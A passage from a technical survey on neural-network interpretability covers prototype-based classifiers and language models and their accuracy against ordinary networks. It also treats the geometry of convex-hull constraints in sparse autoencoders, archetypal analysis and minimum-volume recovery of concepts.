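PIP-Net has the loosest tie to examples because it doesn't use projection, so a researcher has to find the examples after training. Its prototypes can still be more consistent than projected ones. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) compares models by purity, which measures how consistently a prototype falls on the same annotated part of a bird. PIP-Net scores 0.93, while ProtoPNet, which uses projection, scores 0.46. But the original PIP-Net uses a 28-by-28 grid, which is finer than the usual 7-by-7.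 When Janusz and colleagues gave it the 7-by-7 grid and froze most of the backbone, its purity fell to 0.34. The higher score may therefore come more from the grid and the training of the backbone than from the lack of projection.

### Sentences and next words

*This Reads Like That* (Fanconi, Vandenhirtz et al., 2023) applied ProtoPNet's approach to text. A language model such as BERT turns each sentence into one vector, and the prototypes are vectors in the same space. Training periodically moves each prototype to the vector of the nearest training sentence in its class and keeps it there for the last three passes through the data. In one example, a review complained that a film would put viewers to sleep, and its most important prototype was a training review that called another film plodding and poorly written.

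A sentence vector also encodes much that is irrelevant to the task. Fanconi and colleagues therefore learn a non-negative weight wᵢ for each entry and measure the similarity of vectors u and v as

Σᵢ wᵢuᵢvᵢ / (√(Σᵢ wᵢuᵢ²) · √(Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ²))

With BERT, the weights raised accuracy from 80.5% to 82.1% on film reviews and from 78.7% to 86.1% on sorting news by topic. Fanconi and colleagues acknowledge that the best ordinary classifiers do better.

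A model that writes text needs a different design, because it has to score tens of thousands of possible next tokens. A separate score for every pair of prototype and token would take too many parameters. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, solved this with PRISM, a set of models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters. PRISM computes the cosine between the last layer's activation z and each prototype, keeps the k largest positive values a₁, …, a_k, and splits z into

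z = a₁p₁ + … + a_kp_k + r

where the residual r is whatever the prototypes leave out. The output layer W is linear, so each prototype adds aᵢWpᵢ to the token scores. In a children's story about something that "can be fixed with a little", one prototype mainly supported "bit", another "help" and "work", and a third "love" and "care".

Two clustering losses tie the prototypes to data: one pulls each prototype towards its nearest activation in the current batch, and the other pulls each activation towards its nearest prototype. In a test on children's stories, these losses raised the average cosine between a prototype and its nearest activation from 0.18 to 0.99, while prediction error rose only from 1.244 to 1.251. Ley and colleagues chose not to project the prototypes onto training activations, because an activation in a language model usually stands for many possible next tokens, but each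 training position has only one.

After training on educational web text, PRISM's 1.6-billion-parameter model averaged 48.95% on seven benchmarks, and an ordinary model of the same design averaged 48.89%. After training on a second collection of text, PRISM scored 47.3% and the ordinary model 49.7%. However, the equation for z holds for any prototypes, because r makes up the difference. The token scores are exactly Wz, as in an ordinary model, so the prototypes constrain the output only through their influence on training. In ProtoPNet, by contrast, the class scores depend on the input only through the prototypes.

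*Prototype Transformer* (2026) places prototypes inside the language model itself and passes information through them. With a language model as the judge, these prototypes scored higher for interpretability than SAE features or the attention heads of the language model LLaMA.

### Accuracy against ordinary networks

In 2018, Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with an ordinary classifier on six backbones, using bird photographs cropped to the bird. ProtoPNet was more accurate on two older backbones, scoring 78.0% against 75.1% on VGG19, for example. It was less accurate on the other four, with the largest gap, 3.5 points, on ResNet-152. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets with different backbones gave 84.8% accuracy, but it is not fair to compare that combination with a single ordinary network.

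Some later gains came from better pretraining. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) lists accuracies of 79.2% for ProtoPNet and 85.5% for ProtoPool, both under ResNet-50. However, ProtoPNet's figure matches what Chen and colleagues reported for the smaller ResNet-34, and Ma and colleagues report that ProtoPool's backbone was pretrained on iNaturalist, a large collection of wildlife photographs. On ResNet-34, ProtoPool reaches 80.3%, about a point more than ProtoPNet, with a tenth of the prototypes.

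Janusz and colleagues give more recent figures, including some for vision transformers such as DeiT-Small and ViT-B/16. ProtoQuant, their own model, learns its prototypes by a method close to k-means while the backbone stays frozen, then trains a layer of non-negative weights on top. ProtoViT and ProtoPFormer are earlier prototype models for vision transformers. The table shows accuracy in percent:

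| Data | Backbone | Ordinary network | ProtoQuant | Other prototype models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | ResNet-50 | 84.5 | 82.5 | PIP-Net 82.0 |
| Birds | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 88.4 | 87.6 | PIP-Net 84.3 |
| Birds | DeiT-Small | 86.9 | 86.9 | ProtoViT 85.4, ProtoPFormer 84.9 |
| Cars | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 92.4 | 92.6 | PIP-Net 88.2 |
| Cars | DeiT-Small | 89.9 | 91.0 | ProtoViT 91.8, ProtoPFormer 90.1 |
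| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 80.9 | 77.9 | |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 80.7 | 80.1 | |

The best prototype model now comes within three points of the ordinary network in every row, and on cars it is slightly ahead. *DisParQ* (2026) points out that ProtoQuant's backbone is frozen only after it has been trained to classify the target dataset, such as the birds, so these results don't show that ProtoQuant works with a general-purpose network. *DisParQ* reproduced the result on DeiT-Small with 87.0%.

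ProtoQuant's accuracy also depends on having many prototypes. With ConvNeXt-Tiny on the birds, shortening the explanations by limiting each class to its ten strongest prototypes reduced accuracy from 87.8% to 67.2%. Further training after the cut raised it to 86.1%, about two points below the ordinary network. The prototypes are cluster centres that are never projected onto real patches, so they are less closely tied to examples than ProtoPNet's.

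Schlinge and colleagues trained three of the models with a ResNet-50 backbone under the same conditions, which they knew were worse than each model's own recipe. PIP-Net reached 74.0% on the birds, ProtoPNet 70.2% and ProtoPool 67.3%. The order may reflect how well each design tolerates an unfavourable set-up, but the comparison includes no ordinary network. *PiPViT* (2025) tested a prototype model with a vision transformer on four sets of retinal scans. An ordinary Swin transformer did 3.1% better on average, although the two had different backbones.

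### Whether to build interpretability in

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018), also a co-author of the ProtoPNet paper, argues that interpretable models should replace explanations fitted afterwards wherever decisions seriously affect people. An explanation fitted afterwards is usually a second model that imitates the first. It must be wrong somewhere, because a model that always matched the original could replace it. If the explanation agrees with the original 90% of the time, a person affected by one decision can't tell whether their case is among the other 10%.

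An explanation may match a model's output but rely on different features from the original model. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a model that included race to its predictions and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history. A prototype classifier avoids this problem in its last step, because its score sheet shows the actual calculation that produces the prediction.

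Rudin argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate, which is the usual objection to them. Her example is a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences that predicted rearrest in a Florida county about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. She grants that interpretable models take more computation and expertise to build, and that companies can earn more from a secret model. But she thinks that when the stakes are high, the harm from a flawed model outweighs the extra work. She suggests banning black boxes for certain decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

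Much of this evidence comes from data whose features already have a clear meaning, such as age. The argument for prototypes is weakest for image classifiers, which have to learn their features. *This looks like what?* (2025) gives three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable: its final layer is linear, it bases its decision only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The architecture guarantees only the first two. The backbone that turns patches into activations is as opaque as in any other network, and Fanconi and colleagues concede the same about their sentence encoder. The score sheet shows that the classifier treats two patches as similar, but not why, and a person may see no resemblance between them (a later section covers tests of this).

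A full explanation of why ProtoPNet chose one species over all the others may also be too long to read. Schlinge and colleagues found that an average bird photograph activated 1,348 of the model's 2,000 prototypes, meaning that each scored at least a tenth as high as the best match. About 99.3% of the weights in the final layer were zero, so an average class score depended on only about 14 prototypes. A reader can check those, but would need many more to see why all the other species scored lower. A user who sees only the top five gets an incomplete summary, which is one of Rudin's own complaints about explanations fitted after a model is trained.

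Rudin's proposal also requires training a new model, which doesn't help a researcher who has to understand an existing one. Ley and colleagues tried adding prototypes to an already trained language model by training the prototypes and a new output layer, in some versions with a small adapter before them. Prediction error stayed about the same, but the average cosine similarity between a prototype and its nearest activation reached at most 0.47, compared with 0.99 when the model and prototypes were trained together from the start.

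## Working out what a hull constraint rules out

Requiring atoms to lie in the convex hull of the activations rules out some dictionaries. How much this restriction matters depends on which codes researchers allow and whether they centre the activations by subtracting the mean from each one before fitting. They often leave these choices unstated.

### What each kind of code can rebuild

The atoms (3, 1) and (1, 3) can rebuild only the line segment between them if the codes must be non-negative and sum to one. If the codes only have to be non-negative, the atoms can rebuild the whole wedge between their directions. With signed codes, which can also be negative, they can rebuild the whole plane, including (2, −2), which is (3, 1) minus (1, 3).

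The table compares the three kinds of code. The span of a set of points contains all their sums with coefficients of either sign. The middle column applies when there are as many atoms as needed.

| Codes | What atoms inside the hull can rebuild | Fewest free atoms that can rebuild all of a d-dimensional space |
|---|---|---|
| Non-negative, sum to one | the convex hull of the activations | no finite number |
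| Non-negative, any size | the conic hull of the activations | d + 1 |
| Signed | the span of the activations | d |

With signed codes, the hull constraint doesn't reduce what a large enough dictionary can reconstruct, because the hull contains enough independent points to span the data. The constraint matters most when the codes sum to one. Three unconstrained atoms can form a triangle around any cloud of points in a plane, but three atoms inside the hull leave some points uncovered unless the hull is itself a triangle.

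### Centring puts every direction inside the hull

Centring makes no difference when the codes sum to one, because shifting the activations shifts their convex hull and every reconstruction by the same amount. But the conic hull has its tip at the origin, which doesn't move with the data, so a shift can change the cone completely.

With centred activations, as noted earlier, the hull constraint limits only an atom's length. The proof is elementary geometry, not an experimental finding. Let a₁, …, aₙ be centred activations, so that they sum to zero, and let v be any vector in their span:

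v = c₁a₁ + … + cₙaₙ

Some of the coefficients may be negative. Adding the same number t to all of them adds t times the sum of the activations, which is zero, so

v = (c₁ + t)a₁ + … + (cₙ + t)aₙ

If t is large enough, every coefficient is positive. Dividing both sides by s, the sum of the coefficients, turns the right-hand side into a weighted average. The point v/s therefore lies in the convex hull and has the same direction as v. Since v could be any vector in the span of the data, the centred hull contains a point in every direction in that span.

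The hull of the four activations from the first section, (1, 1), (3, 1), (1, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), contains no point on the horizontal axis. Subtracting their mean, (1.625, 1.625), turns them into (−0.625, −0.625), (1.375, −0.625), (−0.625, 1.375) and (−0.125, −0.125). Half the second centred activation minus half the first is (1, 0). Adding t = 0.5 to all four coefficients gives 0, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which sum to 2. Dividing by that sum gives the weights 0, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which produce an atom on the horizontal axis at (0.5, 0). The centred hull extends as far as (0.75, 0) in this direction.

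The result also holds for k-means centres. The centres, weighted by cluster size, also sum to zero, so adding t times the cluster size to each centre's coefficient has the same effect. More generally, the argument works whenever the origin lies strictly inside the hull, and centring is one way to guarantee that.

The effect on the archetypal SAE therefore depends on preprocessing. Standardizing the activations, as Fel and colleagues report doing, lets even the strict form of the method place an atom in any direction that the cluster centres span. Without centring, as in the public code, the constraint can also restrict directions. In Pythia-160m, Brzozowski and Chung measured an average cosine between cluster centres of 0.36 without centring and 0.002 with it. The uncentred value implies that a typical centre is about 53 degrees from the centres' mean direction. If all the centres have a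 positive component along that direction, so does every atom in their hull, which excludes at least half of all directions.

Mixing the two treatments can be worse than using either alone. SAE decoders usually add a constant offset, which researchers often start near the middle of the data. The atoms have to reconstruct what remains after subtracting this offset, even if they come from uncentred activations. In the example, subtracting the mean from (1, 1) leaves (−0.625, −0.625). No weighted sum of the uncentred activations with non-negative weights can produce this, because all their entries are positive.

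### Why training can still fall short

One could shrink all the atoms of an unconstrained TopK SAE by the same factor until they fit inside the centred hull, and enlarge the codes to compensate. The codes would keep their order, so TopK would select the same atoms. In principle, then, the hull constraint need not worsen the SAE's reconstructions.

Brzozowski and Chung centred their activations, but their archetypal SAE still reconstructed less of the variance than the unconstrained one on both models. If the cluster centres span the data, the shortfall must come from training. To reach a direction far from every centre, an atom has to combine many centres so that their other components cancel out. Gradient descent has to find this combination starting with each atom on a single centre.

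Rescaling the weights may make this harder. In one experiment, Brzozowski and Chung used 4,096 centres and the optimizer Adam, with a learning rate of up to 0.0003. Adam can move a parameter by about the learning rate at each step, even if its gradient is tiny. A step that raises 2,000 of an atom's weights from zero to 0.0003 adds 0.6 to their total, so after rescaling the original centre keeps only about 62% of the weight. An atom could therefore drift into an average of thousands of centres even if this barely improves the reconstruction. Their experiments did not measure whether this happens.

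Short atoms are still a disadvantage if training penalises the sum of the codes. Dorrell (2026) explains in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* that ordinary SAEs with this penalty keep every atom at length one, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by lengthening the atoms and shrinking the codes. Dorrell also shows that multiplying each code in the penalty by its atom's length gives the same solutions as fixing the lengths, up to scale. That version would suit atoms in a hull, which may not be able to reach length one.

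### Counting the examples in an atom

The centred hull contains points in every direction, including random ones, so being inside it is no evidence that an atom resembles anything the network has produced. An average of thousands of activations satisfies the constraint but may not be close to any of them.

Researchers could make this visible by reporting two numbers for each atom. One is the largest mixture weight. The other is the effective number of examples,

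N = 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

which equals m for an even mixture of m examples. If the examples have length one and are at right angles to one another, the atom's cosine with its closest example is the largest weight times √N:

| Mixture | Largest weight | Effective number | Cosine with closest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 0.88 |
| Half on one example, half spread evenly over 5,000 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
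| Spread evenly over 10,000 | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.01 |

The second mixture contains 5,001 examples but points almost exactly at one of them, because the average of 5,000 perpendicular vectors is close to zero. The effective number reflects this, while a count of the non-zero weights would be misleading. But if the 5,000 examples share a component, such as an uncentred mean, that component stays in the average and moves the atom away from its main example.

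When the candidate points are cluster centres, the effective number should be counted in original inputs. If every cluster has n members, the effective number of inputs is n times the effective number of centres. Fel and colleagues' 32,000 centres average about 7,800 patches each, so an atom with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 draws on about 17,000 patches. In the larger DINOv2 dictionary, with 128,000 centres, even an atom that equals a single centre averages about 2,900 tokens. These large counts are less of a problem if the members of a cluster are nearly identical. The atom's cosine with its closest real activation shows whether they are.

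### Concepts with two opposite ends

Some concepts have opposite ends, such as male and female. Suppose a layer encodes these ends as (10, 1) and (10, −1), where every activation shares the 10. Without centring, two atoms at these points can rebuild everything in between, but no atom in the hull can point along (0, 1), the axis that separates the two ends. Centring leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so both directions become available. An SAE with non-negative codes still needs one atom for each end. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that this doubles the number of atoms for every such axis and can split one coherent concept into two.

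If codes can be negative, a single atom can represent a pair of opposite concepts. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) proposes keeping the K codes with the largest absolute values. Given the values 0.9, −2.1, 0.4 and 1.5 and K = 2, an ordinary TopK SAE keeps 1.5 and 0.9, while AbsTopK keeps −2.1 and 1.5. In pairs of sentences that differed only in "man" or "woman", one AbsTopK atom had a positive code for "man" and a negative one for "woman". Zhu and colleagues tested the method on four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen3-4B, and reported lower reconstruction error than TopK at most levels of sparsity.

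Other evidence for signed codes is mixed. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), switching from TopK to AbsTopK cut reconstruction error by around 30 to 40% on synthetic data but raised it on both real models tested. The paper suggests that differences in training may explain the conflict with Zhu and colleagues' results. Signed codes also make examples harder to present, because each atom needs inputs from both its positive and negative ends.

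The DINOv2 dictionary in *Into the Rabbit Hull* has non-negative codes, and Fel and colleagues found pairs of atoms in it that point in nearly opposite directions. One pair represents white and black shirts, and another represents vertical and horizontal lines. Two exactly opposite atoms can lie in the same hull only if the origin does too, so these pairs suggest that the constraint left a wide range of directions available. They are weaker evidence about how DINOv2 organises its concepts, because they may mostly reflect the fitting method. Dorrell shows, with a toy model whose data lie along a single line, that the training objective can produce opposite pairs that are active on much of the data.

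### Atoms that fire everywhere except on the object

Fel and colleagues call another group of DINOv2 atoms "Elsewhere" concepts. For ImageNet classes such as rabbit, fox and cat, one of these atoms is among the three most important for classification. It activates on many patches around the animal but not on the animal itself, so a heatmap of its codes makes it look like a background detector.

To find what the atom depends on, Fel and colleagues covered random parts of each picture and measured the atom's code, using 8,000 runs of the network per explanation. A location's score is the average code over the runs where it stayed visible. The highest scores fell on the animal, and removing the animal eliminated the atom's activity. They interpret such an atom as representing "not the object, but the object exists". They suggest that spreading class information across the whole picture helps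 when the object is partly hidden, because the classifier averages over all patches.

The masking test supports the claim that the atom depends on the animal. It is less certain whether DINOv2 computes anything like a logical negation, because attention could copy information about the animal to other patches while some other mechanism prevents the atom from activating on the animal.

A hull constraint doesn't rule out these atoms. The network produces a distinctive activation on the grass beside a rabbit, and averages of such activations lie in the hull. But if a researcher illustrates the atom with its closest patch, the patch may show only grass. The atom is then correctly tied to a real example, but the reader is likely to misunderstand the concept.

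### Sums of several mixtures

The methods so far treat an activation either as one mixture of archetypes or as a sum of directions with no upper limit on their codes. Fel and colleagues propose the Minkowski representation hypothesis, which combines the two. The Minkowski sum of several sets contains every point that one can make by adding one point from each set. Under the hypothesis, the network has groups of landmarks, and an activation is the sum of one weighted average from each of a few active groups:

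x = (mixture of animals) + (mixture of colours) + (mixture of textures)

The weights within each active group are non-negative and sum to one. A brown, fluffy rabbit would be close to one landmark in each group.

Suppose the model has three groups of five landmarks, and the groups vary in independent subspaces. It needs only 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 landmarks, but the hull of all possible activations has a corner for each choice of one landmark per group, which makes 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 corners. Ordinary archetypal analysis would need all 125 as archetypes to rebuild every activation exactly, and each archetype would stand for a combination such as "brown fluffy rabbit". The same problem can arise in the polytopal network of Wedenborg and colleagues, which restricts each chosen layer to a single polytope. Its ImageNet version has 128 archetypes, but three groups of six landmarks would need 216 to give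 every combination its own corner.

An SAE with the 15 landmarks as atoms could also reconstruct these activations, because its codes can take any non-negative values. But it could also produce three times the rabbit landmark with no colour, which the hypothesis excludes. No activation consists of just one landmark, so an uncentred hull may not contain the landmarks themselves.

The main theoretical argument for the hypothesis comes from attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. Each attention head uses softmax weights to average vectors called values, one per token, so its output lies in the convex hull of those values. The layer applies a linear map to each head's output, which leaves the mixing weights unchanged, and adds the results, so the layer's output lies in a Minkowski sum of polytopes, one per head.

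This argument doesn't fully establish the hypothesis, which requires fixed landmarks for all inputs. The values depend on the tokens of the current picture, so the polytopes can change with every input. The network also adds the attention output to the previous activation and passes the result through other layers. Fel and colleagues note that the usual normalisation steps don't fully preserve the structure either, because they rescale each activation by an amount that depends on the input.

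They report three observations from DINOv2's last layer, which they describe as preliminary and compatible with other explanations:

- Straight lines between two activations soon leave the data, while paths that step between neighbouring activations stay close to it. This is weak support. A Minkowski sum of convex sets is itself convex, so it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The observation fits only if different inputs use different groups, or if the data leave much of the sum empty. Paths through real activations would stay close to the data under almost any hypothesis.
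- Archetypal analysis with about 10 archetypes per image matched or beat an SAE's reconstruction error. But the archetypes were fitted to a single image, and ten archetypes span at most nine dimensions around their average. PCA with nine components would do at least as well, so the result may only show that the patches of one image vary in few dimensions. It also tests one mixture, not a sum of several.
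- After clustering, the archetypes formed blocks that tended to be active together. This fits the idea of groups, but it doesn't show that the weights in each group sum to one.

Better evidence that networks represent independent factors as a sum comes from artificial data. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences that combined the outputs of five independent hidden processes. Tracking each process separately takes two dimensions per process, or 10 for all five, while tracking their joint states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242. During training, the number of dimensions that held 95% of the variance fell to about 10, compared with 135 for the joint representation. Larger models with 480-dimensional activations, which had room for all 242 dimensions, gave similar results. Even when the processes were dependent,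 so that tracking them separately made predictions worse, the models still tended to track them separately early in training.

Three of the five processes have three hidden states each. The best prediction for each of these depends on a probability distribution over its states. That distribution is a point in a triangle, so this part of the activation is a sum of mixtures in the sense of the hypothesis. But the data were built from independent parts, and photographs may not divide so neatly.

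### How far the landmarks can be recovered

Even if the hypothesis is true, the activations of one layer don't determine the landmarks. Adding a vector to every animal landmark and subtracting it from every colour landmark leaves all the sums unchanged, so at best one can recover differences within a group. The groups are also ambiguous. Fel and colleagues give the example of a rectangle, which is the sum of a horizontal and a vertical line segment. The horizontal segment is also the sum of two shorter ones, and one can choose their lengths in infinitely many ways. They suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to resolve the ambiguity, but haven't shown that this works.

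The groups may also be curved. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) models an activation as a sum of points on several low-dimensional surfaces, or manifolds. The paper reports smooth curves for temperatures and ages in the language model Llama-3.1-8B, and a cycle for days of the week. Moving an activation from the centre of the "Wednesday" tokens towards the centre of the "Thursday" tokens changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the shape affects what the model does.

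An SAE can represent such a surface with a few atoms that span it, or with many atoms that each cover a small patch. Bhalla and colleagues found that real SAEs mix the two, which fragments the surface. They proved that an idealised decoder recovers a surface in k dimensions under three main conditions: reconstruction error is low, k of the atoms span the surface's subspace, and all cosines between atoms are below 1/(2k − 1), which is 1/3 for a circle (k = 2). In Fel and colleagues' DINOv2 comparison, the largest cosine between two atoms was 0.73 for the TopK SAE and 0.97 for the relaxed archetypal one. Both exceed the limit, so the theorem doesn't apply to either SAE.

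Researchers can still find groups of atoms after training. Bhalla and colleagues fitted a model of which atoms tend to be active together and which exclude one another. On artificial data, the model's groups matched the true surfaces. On real networks, many atoms respond to more than one surface, so they consider the approach unreliable, though still the best currently available.

Curved concepts also show that mixture weights alone can't establish that an atom is tied to its examples. Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle around the origin. An atom that is half Monday and half Thursday lies in the hull and has an effective number of only 2. But it points halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, and its cosine with both Monday and Thursday is 0.22.

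## Recovering concepts that never appear alone

Averaging examples dilutes their differences but keeps whatever they all share. If every picture with stripes also contains an animal, any average of them will too. A pure example, with one concept present and the others absent, would solve the problem, but the data may not include one.

### A triangle without its corners

Suppose a layer has three concepts, at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10), and every activation is a weighted average of them. The purest examples are 70% one concept and 15% each of the other two, which puts them at (1.5, 1.5), (7, 1.5) and (1.5, 7). All other activations lie in the triangle between these three points.

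The best solution for archetypal analysis with K = 3 uses the three purest examples as archetypes, which reconstruct every activation exactly. Each archetype is a real data point, and no other three points in the hull reach zero error. The fit is perfect by every measure the method provides, but none of the archetypes is a true concept.

The archetypes would have to leave the hull to reach the true concepts. The concept at (0, 0) is 2.12 from the nearest example, and the other two are 3.35 away. In general, if the purest example of a concept has a share p of it and the rest is an even mixture of the others, the gap is (1 − p) times the distance from the concept to the average of the others. For (10, 0) this gives 0.3 × 11.18 = 3.35. The required relaxation δ therefore depends on how far apart the concepts are, which is unknown before fitting. The older relaxation, which lets the weights sum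 to anything between 1 − δ and 1 + δ, doesn't help here. It only rescales points in the hull, such as (7, 1.5), so it can't reach (10, 0), which lies outside the conic hull.

The directions between archetypes are still right. Subtracting (1.5, 1.5) from (7, 1.5) gives (5.5, 0), which is parallel to the true difference, (10, 0). Each archetype also lies in exactly the right direction from the centre of the triangle, (3.33, 3.33), but at 55% of the true distance. Centring on the mean activation gives the same result if the mean is at that point.

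This works only because the contamination is symmetric. If the purest example of the second concept were 70% that concept and 30% the third, it would be at (7, 3). The difference from the first archetype would then be (5.5, 1.5), which is 15 degrees away from the second concept's direction.

### Stripes that always come with an object

An SAE can rescale its atoms through the codes, so only their directions from the origin matter. Suppose the activations are uncentred and stripes occur only on m kinds of object, such as zebras, shirts and flags. Let s be the direction for stripes and o₁, …, o_m the directions for the objects, all orthogonal unit vectors. A striped object of kind i has the activation s + oᵢ.

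The atom in the hull that comes closest to s in direction is the even average of the striped objects,

s + (o₁ + … + o_m)/m

With equal weights, the remainder of objects has length 1/√m, so the cosine with s is 1/√(1 + 1/m). Uneven weights would make the remainder longer, as would mixing in plain objects. The last column of the table gives the shift needed to make the atom point exactly along s, as a multiple of the strength of the stripes.

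| Kinds of striped object (m) | Best cosine with "stripes" | Angle | Shift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 45° | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 30° | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 18° | 0.32 |

More variety helps, but slowly, since halving the shift takes four times as many kinds of object.

Centring can solve the problem completely if the same objects also appear without stripes. With equal numbers of striped and plain shirts, the mean activation is o + s/2. Subtracting it leaves s/2 for the striped shirts and −s/2 for the plain ones, so the centred hull contains the exact direction. As the previous section showed, a centred hull contains every direction in the span of the data. If the objects never appear plain, s is not in that span, so no weighted sum of the activations can produce it, even with negative weights.

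### Separability

The simplest condition for recovery is separability, which requires at least one pure example of every concept. Researchers who analyse images recorded at many wavelengths call this the pure-pixel assumption, since some pixel must show only grass and another only asphalt. In topic modelling it is the anchor-word assumption, which says that every topic has a word that appears in no other topic. The pure example equals the concept if the weights sum to one, but it can be any positive multiple of the concept if the codes can have any size, as in an SAE.

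Under separability, the true concepts are the corners of the data's convex hull. K archetypes can then reconstruct the data with zero error only if they match the K concepts. The guarantees for greedy selection of extreme points also assume separability. Alcacer and colleagues warn that archetypal analysis may still miss pure forms in the data, because its algorithm can stop at a local optimum.

De Handschutter, Gillis and colleagues (2019), in *Near-Convex Archetypal Analysis*, measure how far a dataset is from this ideal. They find each concept's largest share in any example. The smallest of these shares is the purity level, which is 1 for separable data and 0.7 in the triangle above. Activations are unlikely to reach a purity of 1, because a single token's activation usually encodes the word, its grammatical role and its position together.

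### The smallest figure around the data

Pure examples are not always necessary. Archetypal analysis approximates the data from the inside, while minimum-volume methods enclose them from the outside. With the concepts as the rows of D, a minimum-volume method minimises

det(DDᵀ), subject to A = ZD

where the codes in Z are non-negative and each row sums to one. The determinant grows with the volume of the figure that the concepts and the origin form, so the method looks for the smallest figure that contains every activation.

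In this example, the same three concepts appear only in mixtures of two, in proportions of 70 to 30. The six possible mixtures are (3, 0), (7, 0), (7, 3), (3, 7), (0, 7) and (0, 3). They form a hexagon, which is the true triangle with its corners cut off. A triangle formed by three archetypes inside the hexagon can't cover all six corners. Extending three alternate sides until they meet gives the true triangle, with an area of 50. Extending the other three gives a triangle with corners at (7, 7), (7, −4) and (−4, 7) and an area of 60.5. The smallest enclosing triangle is the true one, so a minimum-volume fit recovers all three concepts exactly.

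With proportions of 60 to 40, the true triangle still has an area of 50, but the rival triangle, with corners at (6, 6), (6, −2) and (−2, 6), shrinks to 32. A minimum-volume method would therefore return the rival. The two areas are equal when the larger share is exactly two thirds.

The general rule is the sufficiently scattered condition. All possible codes form a simplex with one corner per concept. The convex hull of the observed codes must contain the largest ball that fits inside this simplex, and the hull's boundary may touch the ball only where the ball touches the simplex's boundary. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (Barbarino, Gillis and Saha, 2025) restates the theorem that if this condition holds and the concepts are linearly independent, the minimum-volume solution is unique and equals the true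 concepts, up to their order.

The condition also covers many cases like the stripes. Suppose each of the m objects appears both plain and striped, and a striped object counts as half stripes and half object. Their mixtures include every combination in which stripes don't outweigh the objects. This region contains the required ball, without extra contact, when

m − 1 > √(m + 1)

which holds from m = 4 upwards. Stripes on four kinds of object are therefore enough for exact recovery, even though stripes never appear alone, while the best uncentred hull atom for ten kinds is still 18 degrees off.

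With r concepts, the condition requires each concept to be absent from at least r − 1 examples. The 70-15-15 triangle fails this condition because every example contains some of every concept. The smallest triangle around those data has the three purest examples as its corners, so a minimum-volume method gives the same wrong answer as archetypal analysis. With only two concepts, the condition is equivalent to separability, because the shortest segment that contains a set of points on a line ends at the outermost points.

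Sparse codes make the condition easier to meet. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* reports that random codes almost always satisfy it once each concept is absent from r − 1 examples. This is encouraging for SAEs, whose codes are mostly zero. But the zeros in that experiment had random positions, whereas real concepts often occur together for a reason.

### Limits of minimum-volume fitting

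The theorem requires linearly independent concepts, so it doesn't apply to superposition. The examples in the plane implicitly append a constant entry to every activation. This allows d + 1 concepts in d dimensions, but an overcomplete dictionary has far more.

Noise is another obstacle because, however small it is, some datasets that meet the sufficiently scattered condition still have a minimum-volume solution far from the truth. Barbarino and colleagues prove a robust version under a stronger condition, in which the codes must surround a larger ball (cut off where it extends outside the simplex). At its largest, the ball passes through the simplex's corners and the condition becomes separability. The noise allowed by the theorem shrinks in proportion to 1/r^4.5, where r is the number of concepts. For 100 concepts, that is a factor of a billion. When the data are close to separable, the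 noise limit shrinks as 1/r^1.5, or a factor of a thousand. These are worst-case guarantees, and actual fits may do much better. But the limit applies to every activation, so one large outlier voids the guarantee.

A researcher also can't easily confirm that the condition holds. Checking it is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm is fast in all cases. *Checking the Sufficiently Scattered Condition using a Global Non-Convex Optimization Software* (Gillis and Luce, 2024) shows that a commercial solver can check it in reasonable time if there are not too many concepts. A faster test can rule the condition out but can't confirm it. For each concept, the test checks whether some mixture of the observed codes equals an even mixture of all the other concepts.

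Both tests require the true codes, but a researcher has only fitted ones. In the 70-15-15 example, each archetype coincides with an activation, so that activation's fitted code consists of that archetype alone. This makes the fitted codes perfectly separable even though the true ones are not, so the wrong solution passes.

Abdolali and Gillis (2020), in *Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization*, look for a figure with many data points on its sides, even if a smaller figure would enclose the data. If the data in the 60-40 example also include even mixtures of each pair, at (5, 0), (0, 5) and (5, 5), each side of the true triangle has three points on it, compared with only two for the smaller triangle, so their method picks the true one. The method also works with more concepts than dimensions. However, it finds the sides by solving mixed integer programs, which would take a great deal of computation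 at the size of an SAE dictionary, and it still relies on examples in which some concepts are absent.

### Archetypes that may leave the hull

A compromise is to keep archetypes near the data without forcing them inside the hull. Javadi and Montanari (2017), in *Non-negative Matrix Factorization via Archetypal Analysis*, minimise

𝒟(X; H) + λ𝒟(H; X)

where X holds the data and H the archetypes. The term 𝒟(X; H) is the sum of squared distances from the data points to the hull of the archetypes, which is the usual error. 𝒟(H; X) is the sum of squared distances from the archetypes to the hull of the data. As λ grows without limit, the method becomes ordinary archetypal analysis. As λ approaches zero, it picks the archetypes closest to the data among those that enclose them.

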